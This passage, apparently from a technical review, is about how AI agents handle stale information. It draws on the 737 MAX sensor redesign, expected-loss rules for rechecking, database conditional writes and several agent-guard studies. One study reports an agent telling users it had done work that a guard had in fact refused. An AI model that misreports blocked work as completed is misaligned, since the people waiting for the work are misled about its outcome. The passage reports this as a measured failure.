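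The pilots could override MCAS throughout, using either those switches or a cutout that disabled the stabiliser's motor. The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had used the cutout and landed safely. Investigators disagree about how much to blame the Ethiopian crew. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes Ethiopia's investigators, who named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. The US investigators, the NTSB, agree that false sensor values set off those commands, and think a bird probably broke the sensor. But Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that they also said the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even if the NTSB is right, the override is weak protection, because it saves the aircraft only if the crew diagnoses the fault quickly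 amid several other alarms.

### What Boeing changed

Boeing's redesign still lets MCAS move the stabiliser, because the aircraft needs MCAS to meet handling rules. The new protections check the data MCAS uses and limit how much it can do if that data is wrong.

The flight computers now compare the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on. The threshold allows for normal differences between the two sides of the aircraft. With only two sensors, the computers can tell that at least one is wrong but not which, so switching off is the safe response. The aircraft can do without MCAS because it rarely enters the conditions in which MCAS operates. When the readings agree closely enough, the computers use the median of the two readings and their own previous output, which smooths out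 small oscillations in either reading.

Once MCAS activates because the angle has risen above the threshold, it also now can't activate again until the angle has fallen well below it. Using the switches pauses MCAS but doesn't reset it for another activation. A further limit stops MCAS if the stabiliser has moved too far from where it was at the first activation. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, MCAS will never command more than the pilot can counteract "using the control column alone". The pilots can therefore override MCAS even if they haven't yet worked out what is wrong.

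Boeing also repaired a warning that should have alerted pilots when the two sensors disagreed. On the original MAX, it worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge, so without the gauge, the lack of a warning didn't mean the sensors agreed.

### When both sources share a fault

Comparing two sources reveals only the difference between their errors. If the true angle is *a* and the two sensors are wrong by *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, the computers compare *a* + *e*<sub>1</sub> with *a* + *e*<sub>2</sub>, so the true angle cancels out and leaves *e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>. If only one sensor reads 21 degrees too high, the comparison easily catches it, but if both do, the difference is zero and they pass.

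Such a coincidence is very unlikely if the sensors fail independently. If each is faulty on one flight in 10,000, both would be faulty on one flight in 100 million. But if 1% of faults affect both sensors, say because a workshop calibrated them with the same faulty equipment, both would be faulty about a hundred times as often, on one flight in a million. Faults with a common cause are also more likely to push both readings in the same direction, so that comparing them doesn't reveal the fault.

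A third sensor from the same workshop would not solve this, because the check must not share the cause of the error. The maker of the MAX's sensors added a final independent check to its repair instructions, and the FAA required airlines to test both sensors on every aircraft before it flew again. The test uses a fixture to hold each sensor at a known angle and compares the reading with that angle instead of with the other sensor.

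An agent's two sources may be much less independent than two sensors. They might be replicas of one database, or news articles based on one post, as with Gemini CLI. A second model that reviews the same response isn't an independent source either. In SilentGuard's tests, another model judged each result and blocked the ones it rejected, but the agents still gave wrong counts in 70.8% of runs with a fault. When the judge also saw the results of the extra queries, this fell to 6.1%. The judge was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the new evidence.

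The extra queries can also miss errors because they go to the same service. Suppose the catalogue wrongly matches five other samples when searched for "liver". It will count 35 liver samples and 85 others, which still add up to 120. The researchers tested a fault of this kind, in which the service matched word stems instead of whole words. Their check flagged none of the 36 tasks, although 32 of the counts were wrong.

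The redesigned MAX can also end up relying on one sensor. If the computers detect an electrical fault in the other, MCAS keeps operating without a second reading to compare. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one did occur, MCAS could still issue a false command, but only once and by at most 2.5 degrees.

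## When should an agent recheck, go ahead or stop?

Whether an agent should recheck a fact before acting depends on how fast the fact changes, how much harm a wrong action would do and how much effort the recheck takes.

### A simple model of staleness

Suppose invalidating changes to a record arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* per hour. The chance that none has arrived in the *a* hours since the agent read the record is e<sup>−*ma*</sup>, so the chance that the information is no longer valid is

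1 − e<sup>−*ma*</sup>

The expected loss from acting without rechecking is the probability that the action is wrong multiplied by the loss a wrong action would cause. Rechecking is worthwhile when it reduces this expected loss by more than the loss the check itself causes.

For example, take a record that changes once every two hours on average, where one change in five is invalidating. Then *m* = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 an hour. A wrong action costs £1,000 and a recheck costs £2, including the delay. If the information is five minutes old, the expected loss is

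£1,000 × (1 − e<sup>−0.1 × 5/60</sup>) ≈ £8.30

so the agent should recheck. The expected loss reaches £2 when the information is about 72 seconds old, and rechecking pays from then on.

For short ages, the expected loss is roughly the cost of a wrong action times *ma*, so the break-even age falls as that cost rises. It is about 7 seconds if a wrong action costs £10,000 and about 24 minutes if it costs £50.

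A recheck leaves some risk, because a change can still arrive before the agent acts. If the agent acts one second later, the expected loss from that gap is about 3 pence, so another recheck at £2 isn't worthwhile. But a company that made a million such payments a year would lose about £28,000 through the one-second gap, which may justify the engineering to make the check part of the payment.

### Where the model fails

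Changes often come in bursts. Suppose no invalidating changes reach the record 99% of the time, but they arrive at ten an hour in the other 1%, while staff are dealing with an incident. The average is still 0.1 an hour. But during an incident, five-minute-old information has a 57% chance of being invalid, and the expected loss is £565, not the £8.30 calculated from the average rate.

Agents are also especially likely to act during incidents, because the same event can prompt both the agent's action and a change in the state it relies on. A faulty batch of kettles brings in refund requests, and it also leads other agents to pay refunds and managers to cut the limits. The one-second gap costs 3 pence only if changes are unrelated to the agent's timing. An attacker who can make the change within that second can cause the full £1,000 loss.

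The rate is often unknown as well. If engineers watch a record for 30 hours and see no invalidating change, the rate could still be 0.1 an hour, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. The formula is therefore most useful for finding which facts and actions need attention. Engineers should assume a much higher rate whenever there are signs of an incident.

### What "age of information" measures

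Network research on cars that broadcast safety messages to each other led to a formal theory of how fresh a receiver's information is. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines age as the time since the source generated the newest update the receiver has. If that update has timestamp *u*, the age at time *t* is *t* − *u*. The age rises steadily until a newer update arrives, then drops to that update's travel time.

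For the same number of updates, regular spacing gives a lower average age than irregular spacing. If *Y* is the time between updates and they arrive instantly, the average age is E[*Y*<sup>2</sup>] / 2E[*Y*], where E means the average. Hourly updates give an average age of 30 minutes. Alternating gaps of 10 and 110 minutes give about 51 minutes with the same number of updates, because most of the time falls within the long gaps.

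Sending updates as fast as possible can make the receiver's information older, because the updates queue up and arrive late. The same could happen if all of a company's agents reread a busy database before every step.

Harm doesn't depend on age alone, so Yates and colleagues also describe penalties that rise with age in whatever way suits the application. The expected loss in the £1,000 example is one such penalty. But a price read yesterday is a day old whether or not it has changed since. *Average Age of Changed Information in the Internet of Things* (2020) and *Information Freshness for Timely Detection of Status Changes* (2020) discuss measures that take the content into account, such as "age of incorrect information", which combines time with the size of the receiver's error. These measures are useful for evaluating a system afterwards, but an agent can't find out how wrong its copy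 is without rechecking.

### Time limits on cached facts

Engineers usually give each cached fact a time limit, or "time to live", after which software fetches it again. AWS recommends setting one for every cache entry except those that the software updates whenever it writes to the database.

In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) tested such limits on simulated records of a company's software licences. They asked an agent 180 questions and counted an answer as stale if it was wrong when they asked but had been right when the system last fetched the data. The table shows the results 28 days after the cache was built, with scheduled refreshes on and off.

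| Fact | Time limit | Stale answers, refresh on | Stale answers, refresh off |
|---|---|---|---|
| User status | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Licence assignments | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |

The contract terms were 29 days old in both cases but caused no errors because contracts rarely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that exposure depends on the time limit multiplied by the rate of change. This product is *ma* in the formula, with *a* at its maximum. They recommend setting limits from measured rates, but this may be hard to do. They found no public figures for how often licences are reassigned or prices change, so they used their own judgement to set those rates in the simulation.

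If a source can report its own changes, the agent doesn't have to guess when to recheck it. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, changed a file after an agent had read it, then scored the agent's answer against the new contents. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of 40 questions correctly with no notice and 26 with an alert that the file had changed. It answered 36 correctly when it had to read the differences before answering, and all 40 when software replaced the old text in its context. Replacing the text also used fewer tokens than any alternative. However, the software could catch every change because all edits went through a channel it monitored, and few outside services offer such a channel.

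### A recheck must be able to change the action

A time limit on a stored fact cannot account for how much harm a mistake would do, because that depends on the action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has remembered a shipping address for sixty days. The agent can reasonably use the address for some routine printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

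They also allow for checks that are sometimes wrong and for the cost of refusing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, a check costs £2 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and refusing to ship costs £20. Their formulas then give three ranges, depending on the loss if the parcel goes to the wrong place:

- *Below about £62*, the agent should ship without checking. Even if the check reported a wrong address, there would be only a 50% chance that it was right, so for losses under £40 the agent would ship anyway and the check would be worthless.
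- *Between £62 and £1,440*, it should check, then ship only if the check confirms the address.
- *Above £1,440*, it should refuse without checking. A confirmation would still leave a 1.2% chance that the address was wrong, and removing the rest of the risk isn't worth the price of the check.

If the check were never wrong, it would be worth making for any larger loss too, as long as it cost less than £18.

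Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle and tested it on 600 simulated cases, each run three times. It let no harmful actions through and spent 38% less on checks than a policy of checking everything, which let harmful actions through in 23.7% of cases. Checking everything presumably failed because some facts could not be checked and some checks gave wrong answers. The gate was safe partly because it allowed an action in only 44% of cases. It did worse in a second simulated environment, where it let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases and the agent completed 28.0% of its tasks, compared with 35.5% without any checks.

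### Can the model judge when to look again?

Software can apply these rules if someone supplies the costs and rates. Otherwise the model has to judge, and Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) that 18 models did this poorly. They showed people conversations in which a user asks about something the agent looked up earlier, varied how much time had passed, and asked them whether the agent should look it up again. They kept the 3,016 cases where people clearly agreed and scored the models so that guessing would earn 50%.

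The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with them. Most models looked things up more often overall when given timestamps, including when people thought it unnecessary. Reminding models to consider the elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models, and training on such cases greatly improved the smaller models that Cheng and colleagues could train. Newer models may do better, and people's preferences are only a rough guide to when a recheck is worthwhile.

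Showing agents how fresh each fact is may not be enough either. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave agents a limited number of checks and a simple freshness signal, but the signal didn't measurably lead them to check the fact that mattered. The result was inconclusive and covers only one wording of the signal. Checks are limited in practice because a recheck competes with the task it serves, as *ERRAND* (2026) points out. The Gemini agent that ran out of actions before approving its insurance claims had this problem.

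### When no fresh reading is available

Sometimes an agent should recheck but can't. If a supplier's payment comes due while the fraud-status service is down, the company has four options:

| Option | What happens to the payment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent holds it until the service returns | Late fees, or a supplier that stops delivering |
| Ask a person | A finance officer decides | The officer may have only the same old information |
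| Take a smaller, reversible step | The agent schedules it for tonight and can still cancel | Nobody checks again before tonight |
| Continue on the last known good state | The agent pays because the supplier was clear this morning | The fraud team has frozen the supplier since |

Asking a person helps if they can find out something the agent can't, for example by phoning the fraud team. If a reversible step exists, it is often the best choice, because it lets the work continue and reduces the harm if the agent is wrong. Choosing between refusing and continuing is harder.

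*Static stability using Availability Zones*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, makes the case for continuing. It describes a system as statically stable if it keeps working when something it depends on is impaired, even though it may miss updates. In EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, each physical server keeps a local copy of the information it needs to route network traffic. If the system that distributes changes fails, the server may not receive updates about a new machine or security rule, but existing traffic still flows. Distributing changes involves more components than the servers' routine work, so it is more likely to fail, and most customers would rather be unable to start new machines than lose the ones they have.

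AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* (2022) similarly recommends that a system refresh its configuration data at fixed intervals and, if a refresh fails, use the previous value and raise an alarm. AWS warns against responding to a network timeout by trying to refresh everything, because this puts an unexpected load on another component. If a thousand agents all retried their checks whenever a source slowed down, they could prevent it from recovering.

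This argument is strongest when stopping would do harm and continuing preserves an arrangement that was working. It is weaker if the missing update is a security rule to block an attacker, because the server will keep letting the attacker in. It is weaker still for a payment or deletion, which makes a new change based on old information. Amazon's own practice reflects this difference. AWS's Auto Scaling service, which adds and removes virtual machines as demand changes, stops removing them when reliable measurements are missing.

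The reason to refuse is that some actions can't be undone. A company that holds a payment can still make it tomorrow, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. Refusing also has a cost, so the agent needs to compare that cost with the expected loss from paying. In the £1,000 example, suppose that holding back a justified payment costs £50. The expected loss from paying reaches about £50 when the last reading is about half an hour old, and after that the agent should stop.

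The example therefore has two time limits. After 72 seconds the agent should try to recheck but may use the old value if it can't, and after half an hour it should stop using the old value. Slides published by USENIX recommend a similar pair of "soft" and "hard" limits for caches, adjusted to how often the data changes. If a wrong action, such as deleting the only copy of a customer database, would cost £1 million, the hard limit falls to about two seconds, so in effect the agent should always get a fresh reading before acting.

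### When the guard itself is wrong

A refusal is only as reliable as the information it is based on. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested this with a guard that keeps its own record of a project. The agent carries out the steps of a procurement plan as a user asks for them. It must do each step once, after the steps it depends on, and must not do cancelled steps. Over 44 turns, the user asks for some steps too early, mentions finished steps in ways that sound like new orders, cancels one step, and explicitly orders one to be redone.

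The researchers varied how the agent received the record of the project. The agent had either the conversation alone, an accurate checklist, an instruction each turn such as "already done", or the same instruction plus a guard that blocked any step the record ruled out. In the last two setups, a model built the record from the user's plan, and software marked a step as done only when there was a receipt for it. The table gives the share of 128 ten-step projects that each agent completed without error.

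| What the agent had | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and guard | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Even when agents could see the checklist, they repeated steps it marked as done, much as agents in other tests ignored reminders. The guard made up for these mistakes. Its advantage over instructions alone is less certain for Qwen3-235B, partly because the scoring counted a receipt number quoted in a refusal as a repeated step.

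Zhang and colleagues then corrupted the guard's record at random, using Qwen3-235B and 15-step projects. The agent completed 98% of the projects when the record was accurate, 72% when it had an average of 0.8 errors per project, 41% with 1.9 errors and 6% with 6.5. With the same instructions but no guard, only the conversation, it had completed 34%. A guard with about two errors in its record was therefore barely better than no guard, and one with more than six was much worse.

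In projects with one error, falsely marking a step as done was fatal in all 12 cases, while losing a dependency between steps was fatal in none of 16. A false "done" mark usually caused harm without a refusal, because the agent believed the instruction and skipped the step. Rebuilding the list of finished steps from the receipts corrected the guard's decision at 409 of the 417 points where corruption had changed it. The researchers calculated this from logs after the runs, and the receipts were intact.

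A guard can also match a request to the wrong step. When another model reworded the users' requests, the matching software still got 97.6% right, but the share of projects completed with the guard fell from 100% to 78%. Each project involves many requests, and one wrong match is enough to keep it from being completed.

The guard made results worse on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent can recognise from ordinary text when it is time to do something. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with the conversation alone and 0.72 when it could also see the record. It scored 0.55 with a guard that enforced another model call's judgement of what was due. That guard blocked about 22 choices per run, of which 17 were correct. By contrast, a guard built from an airline's written policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate on customer-service tasks from 39% to 54%. A guard's refusals are more trustworthy when they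 depend on a fact that software can look up than when they depend on another model call's interpretation of a text.

Whoever is waiting for the work also needs to know when the guard refuses it. At first, the guard reported a refusal to the agent only on the next turn, and in 70 of 86 refusals Qwen3.6-35B's reply to the user read as if it had done the work. When the guard reported the refusal before the agent replied, this happened in none of 89 refusals.

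## Which checks work at the moment of action?

A guard can look up the right fact in the right system and still let a harmful action through, because the fact can change between the lookup and the write. Suppose two workers are handling the same 80 GBP refund:

1. Worker A reads the order and finds that nobody has refunded it.
2. Worker B reads the order and finds the same.
3. Worker A marks the order as refunded and sends 80 GBP.
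4. Worker B marks the order as refunded and sends another 80 GBP.

Both checks were correct when they ran. Checking closer to the action shortens the time in which the state can change, but doesn't eliminate it. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) derives a stricter requirement from older work on such races: a successful check must stay protected until the action has used it.

### Making the check part of the write

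A *conditional write* meets this requirement by giving the database the check and the change in a single command. In SQL, the usual language for databases, a version check on the refund could look like this:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 4711 AND version = 11;
```

The agent read the order at version 11, and every change to the order raises that number. The command marks the order as refunded only if it is still at version 11. A condition check tests the facts that justify the refund instead:

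```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 4711
  AND delivered AND defect AND NOT refunded;
```

If someone has since corrected the customer's name on the order, the order is at version 12, so the first command does nothing and the second goes through. If another worker has already issued the refund, neither command goes through.

*Transaction Isolation*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used PostgreSQL database, explains what happens when two such commands arrive together. The second waits for the first to finish, then tests its conditions again on the updated record. Worker B's command would therefore find the refund and change nothing. The database would report zero changed rows, not an error, so Worker B's software has to update the order first and send money only if a row changed.

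Both commands test only the order. The refund also depends on the limit and the agent's authority, which are in other records, and a check that covers them is harder to build.

### Version checks in everyday systems

Many systems that agents use already offer a version check. A web server can send a record with an *ETag*, a label for the record's current version. A program returns this label in the If-Match header when it requests a change to the record. If the label is out of date, the server must not make the change and normally answers with error 412. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, say the purpose is to prevent "lost updates", in which one program accidentally overwrites another's work. The standard's replacement, announced by the RFC Editor (2022), keeps the rule.

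If-Match is meant to stop a write after any change to the resource, even a harmless one. HTTP also has "weak" labels, which a server can leave unchanged when a new version is an acceptable substitute for the old one, as with small updates to a weather report. The standard therefore doesn't allow weak labels to satisfy If-Match.

The header also protects nothing if the server ignores it. In a discussion among the standard's maintainers, Strauss pointed out that a server may ignore the header for any record that has no ETag. A Microsoft engineer asked whether the standard's "must" therefore binds only servers that choose to support the header, and Thomson (2025) agreed. Developers should therefore test the check by sending an outdated ETag and confirming that the server refuses the request. A program can also omit the header. GIG Cymru's *Concurrency control*, a standard for software engineers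 in the Welsh health service, calls for servers to refuse such requests with error 428.

Kubernetes stores a version number called resourceVersion with every object it manages. It rejects an update if the update's number differs from the stored one, as support.tools' *kubernetes apply client side vs server side* explains. This check would not have protected the canary in the staged Kubernetes experiment, because the service was still running the bad image when agent B copied it. The fix came 2.1 seconds later, and no check at the moment of action can catch a later change.

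### Harmful and harmless changes that look alike

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares these guards using a test called ShiftGuard. The test covers sixteen operations that engineers might give an agent, such as restarting a failed job, deleting a file that nothing refers to, or granting someone a role, and each operation has a list of conditions. For example, an agent may promote a data snapshot only if the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, policy allows the promotion, and the data is intact.

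The test pairs harmful changes with harmless ones. Suppose the agent has seen version 17 of the snapshot. In one trial, the snapshot then fails validation and moves to version 18. In another, an audit counter advances and the snapshot also moves to version 18. In a third, someone writes a monitoring note elsewhere and the snapshot stays at version 17. Only the failed validation should stop the promotion.

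For the main comparison, a script proposed the correct action and another program made a change between the guard's check and the write. The researchers ran each operation on a real PostgreSQL database 20 times in each of eleven situations, for a total of 3,520 trials per guard. One situation had no change, five had a change that invalidated the action, and five had benign counterparts of those changes. The *global check* in the table blocks an action if anything in the system has changed, and the *row lock* makes other writers wait while the agent checks and writes.

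| Guard | Unsafe writes | Benign changes blocked | Safe completion | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate check before writing | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Global check | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

The 45.5% is five situations out of eleven, so every invalidating change led to an unsafe write without a guard. The 80% also reflects the design, because four of every five benign changes touched the record the agent had read. Neither figure estimates rates in a working system.

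Safe completion counts any trial in which the record ended in the intended, valid state, even if the agent didn't put it there. Under each of the global, version and condition checks, there were 700 trials in which the guard stopped the agent but the work was already done. Excluding those trials, the agent completed 1,920 actions under the condition check, which is every action that was safe to take, 640 under the version check and 320 under the global check. The gap between the guards is therefore wider than the published percentages suggest.

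The row lock scores highest because the competing change has to wait until the agent has finished. This works when the lock lasts half a millisecond. If an agent held the lock while its model was running or while it waited for a manager to respond, everybody else who needed the record would have to wait too.

The condition check's clean record shows only that the database enforces the conditions it receives, not that people can supply the right ones. Zheng and colleagues used the same conditions to decide which changes were invalidating. A separate program scored the results, but its list of requirements for the sixteen operations matches the guard's.

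To see whether the result held for real models, the researchers also collected 3,456 proposals from three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) and replayed every proposal under every guard. The guards ranked in the same order, with safe completion at 34.1% for the global check, 41.7% for the version check and 73.3% for the condition check.

A version check needlessly blocks more attempts when more writers are changing the record. In a simulation with sixteen other writers, it needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the other writers' changes were benign, and 45.5% when 70% were. With only one other writer, it needlessly blocked 5.8% even when 70% of the changes were benign. A version check may therefore be adequate for a record that few others change. But the simulated agents paused for at most 0.3 seconds between reading and writing, and many more records will have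 changed by the time a real agent has waited an hour for approval.

### Why a separate check failed, then almost never did

The separate check did no better than no guard when the researchers forced a change between the check and the write. In the simulation, other programs wrote at random times. With the separate check, at most 0.2% of attempts (one in 400) produced unsafe writes, compared with 66.0% with no guard in the busiest setting.

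Both results are right, and timing explains the difference. The separate check rereads the record after the agent's 0.3-second pause and writes immediately afterwards, so the gap between check and write is well under a millisecond. With sixteen writers, the record changed during about three quarters of the pauses, which implies nearly five changes a second. At that rate, the record would change during a 0.3-millisecond gap about once in 700 attempts. If the check and the write were separate web requests a tenth of a second apart, the record would change between them in more than a third of attempts.

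A separate check is a reasonable stopgap when the system offers no conditional write, the gap between check and write is tiny, and changes happen at random times. It does not protect against an attacker who can time a change to fall in that gap, or against a rare duplicate that would cost millions.

A policy engine in another system has the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues tested a design that asked an outside service for permission and then made a conditional write that left out the policy condition. The design produced unsafe writes in 9.1% of the forced trials. Those were all the trials where someone revoked the permission after the service had answered. In simulated traffic, the rate was at most 0.5%.

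### Version numbers and confidence from the model

A version check requires the version number of the record the agent read, and developers might let the model supply it along with the rest of its request. In the replay of the 3,456 proposals, 4.9% of decisions resulted in unsafe writes when the check used the model's number, and none did when the surrounding software recorded the number as it served the record.

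A version check can pass when it shouldn't if the agent submits the wrong version number. Suppose the agent sees version 17 of a snapshot but writes 18 in its request. Before the write, the snapshot fails validation, which changes its version to 18. The numbers now match, so the database promotes a snapshot that has just failed validation.

The 4.9% average came entirely from Phi-4-mini, which misstated the version in 43.7% of its proposals; 14.7% of its proposals became unsafe writes. Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B produced no unsafe writes. In a separate run, Llama-3.2-3B had an unsafe-write rate of 14.8%, which rose to 31.7% when the researchers collected its proposals again on other hardware. The rates for two larger models were 0.1% for Gemma4-31B and 1.1% for Qwen3.5-27B. Since the software already handles the version number when it serves the record, there is little reason to rely on the model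 to copy it.

The model's stated confidence is no use as a guard either. Zheng and colleagues asked for a confidence score with every proposal and measured how often a safe proposal scored higher than an unsafe one. Chance would give 50%. The three models ranged from 41% to 57%, and the two larger ones scored 49% and 53%. The highest of ten confidence bands held 87% of the proposals, so the scores did very little to distinguish them.

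We should expect this, and a better model would not change it much. The harmful and harmless versions of a trial can look identical to the agent because they differ in a change it can't see.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

An agent may retry an action after it is refused. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four models and 1,839 refusals. Every refusal followed an invalidating change, so no retry could be safe. They varied the information in the refusal. The table gives the share of refusals after which the agent retried, with Llama-3.2-3B listed separately because it behaved so differently from the others.

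| Content of the refusal | Llama-3.2-3B | Other three models | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 96.5% | 31.2% | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current record | 86.7% | 5.4% | 26.6% |
| A condition failed, with the current record | 13.3% | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 4.6% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The total fell from 48.2% to 1.6%, partly because of better wording. For three of the models, though, most of the improvement came from showing them the true state of the record. Showing Llama the true state had little effect until the refusal also indicated that a condition had failed. Naming the condition reduced retries by a further 3.6 percentage points overall, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter.

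A condition check will block these retries anyway, so a good refusal mainly prevents wasted effort. A version check forces the agent to reread the record but can't ensure that it draws the right conclusion. Once the agent has read the new version, its retry carries the new version number and passes the check whatever the record now contains, so the content of the refusal matters more.

### When the condition is in another table

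One of ShiftGuard's operations deletes a file if nothing refers to it. The references are in a different table from the file's record, so a condition on that record can't detect a new reference. The obvious repair is to make the delete command conditional on the other table having no references to the file.

Zheng and colleagues tried this with 100 trials for each timing. If another program had already saved a new reference when the delete command started, the added condition stopped every deletion. If the two overlapped, it stopped none:

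1. The other program locks the file's record and adds a reference, but has not yet committed it.
2. The delete command starts. It can't see the uncommitted reference, and it waits for the lock.
3. The other program commits the reference and releases the lock.
4. The delete command continues and deletes a file that is now in use.

The cause, according to PostgreSQL's manual, is that in the database's default mode a waiting command takes account of changes to the record it was waiting for, but not of changes to other records since the command started. The delete command's condition is sound, but the database evaluates it against an old view of the references.

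In the repair that worked, the software locks the file's record, then checks for references with a new command in the same transaction. Because the command is new, the check covers everything committed up to that moment. This prevented every unsafe deletion and raised the typical time only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

Locking works only if every program that adds a reference takes the same lock first. A single script that skips this step can still add a reference between the check and the action. PostgreSQL also has a stricter mode, Serializable, which detects such conflicts and cancels one of the transactions. Developers must be ready to rerun the cancelled transaction, and programs that add references must use the mode too. Neither method covers records held by another company or in a system the database doesn't control.

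### ATR and the reasons behind a decision

ATR, the checking system that Lyu and colleagues illustrate with the refund, keeps track of the reasons for an action from the first reading to the commit. It works as follows:

1. When the agent reads something, ATR saves the value and its version.
2. When the agent makes a decision, ATR saves the premises. Each premise is a small piece of code that can test whether the condition still holds, with links to the readings it depends on and the action it supports. The model's written reasoning doesn't count as a premise.
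3. When a reading changes, ATR follows the links and tests only the premises that the change could affect.
4. Just before the action, ATR reads all the required evidence again and repeats the test. A lost notification about an earlier change therefore does no harm.
5. ATR sends the action to the target system along with the versions it has just checked, and the target commits only if they still match. If they don't, ATR checks again.

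The test has four possible outcomes:

- *Keep* means the action can stand, as when the limit falls only to 90.
- *Refresh* means ATR updates a detail that doesn't affect the decision, such as the customer's display name, and lets the refund go ahead.
- *Replan* means the action has lost its justification but the task may not have, as when the item turns out to have no defect.
- *Block* means the action must not go out, as when the limit falls to 50 or another worker has paid. ATR also blocks when it can't test a critical premise because, say, the policy store doesn't respond.

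If several changes arrive together, the most severe outcome wins, so a new display name and a limit of 50 lead to a block.

### What ATR's guarantee assumes

Lyu and colleagues argue that an action can't commit through ATR if a critical premise is false, provided that the premise's evidence is among the versions the target checks and five assumptions hold:

- *The links are complete.* Every fact that could affect the refund has a recorded path to it.
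- *The tests are right.* The code for "within the limit" really does compare 80 with the current limit.
- *Versions track changes.* If the limit changes, so does its version.
- *Each version belongs to the value ATR tested.* If ATR read the limit as 100 and then fetched the version separately, someone could cut the limit in between, and ATR would attach the new version to the old value.
- *The target enforces the match.* It compares the versions and commits the refund in one step.

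The last assumption is hard to meet when the evidence is in several systems. Lyu and colleagues tested a case where someone changes the refund limit after ATR checks a refund but before the refund reaches the target. The target committed the refund in all 100 runs when it compared only the order's version, because changing the limit doesn't change the order. It rejected the refund in all 100 runs when it also compared the policy's version. The runs repeat one sequence of events, so they show the mechanism but don't estimate how often it would matter.

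In that test, the target could check the policy's version, but a payment company's server can't do this because it has no access to a shop's policy store. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the shop could instead use a reservation or a lease to keep the outside fact from changing for a time, or refuse actions that can't be reversed.

ATR reached the intended outcome in all 210,000 runs of the main evaluation, which repeat 15 cases: five changes in each of three scenarios (refunds, repairs to cloud services, and purchasing). The developers wrote the rules and used them to define the right answers, and no language model took part. The perfect score is useful confirmation that the program implements its rules correctly, but it is a much smaller result than a reader might expect from the number of runs.

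The comparison with simpler methods is more useful. With no check, all 126,000 unsafe actions went out. Replanning after every version change stopped them but also interrupted all 84,000 safe ones. Testing every premise each time, without following links, made no mistakes, and neither did ATR. ATR was faster, taking 9.3 microseconds compared with about 2.6 milliseconds when the agent had 4,093 recorded readings, but neither delay matters to an agent that takes seconds to choose an action. Following links could save more time if each test required a slow call to another system, but the timings exclude such calls. For most companies, testing every premise just before the action would be a simpler place to start, and it doesn't depend on the links being complete.

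Lyu and colleagues deleted the only link between a critical fact and the action in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe trials. ATR then wrongly allowed the action in 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe trials, which means nothing else in the system compensated for a missing link.

### Who writes the conditions?

In both ShiftGuard and ATR, developers wrote the conditions by hand. This is manageable for sixteen operations, but a large company may have thousands, and the people who write the code may not know why a payment must wait.

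Software might be able to draft the conditions. *Contract2Tool* (2026) investigates whether software can learn a tool's preconditions and effects from observable evidence, and *GIST-CMTF* (2026) lists the possible sources as tool names, descriptions, technical specifications, documentation and records of past runs. Both papers concern choosing which tools to show an agent, where a missing condition might only waste a call, but a guard needs a higher standard. Records of past runs are also unlikely to reveal a condition that has never failed. Zheng and colleagues note that conditions inferred by software are known to be incomplete, and Lyu and colleagues would treat any premise written by a model as untrusted until someone has connected it to working code.

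ShiftGuard tested its condition check on five hazards that the declared conditions didn't cover, running each 20 times. The check let every one through. For example, the conditions for granting a role required an approval but didn't account for the approval expiring.

| Hazard outside the declared conditions | Condition check | Version check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone promotes a newer snapshot | Missed | Caught |
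| An approval for a role expires | Missed | Caught |
| Another replacement of the same password or key begins | Missed | Caught |
| Something starts using a file marked for deletion | Missed | Missed |
| The pool of spare workers runs out | Missed | Missed |

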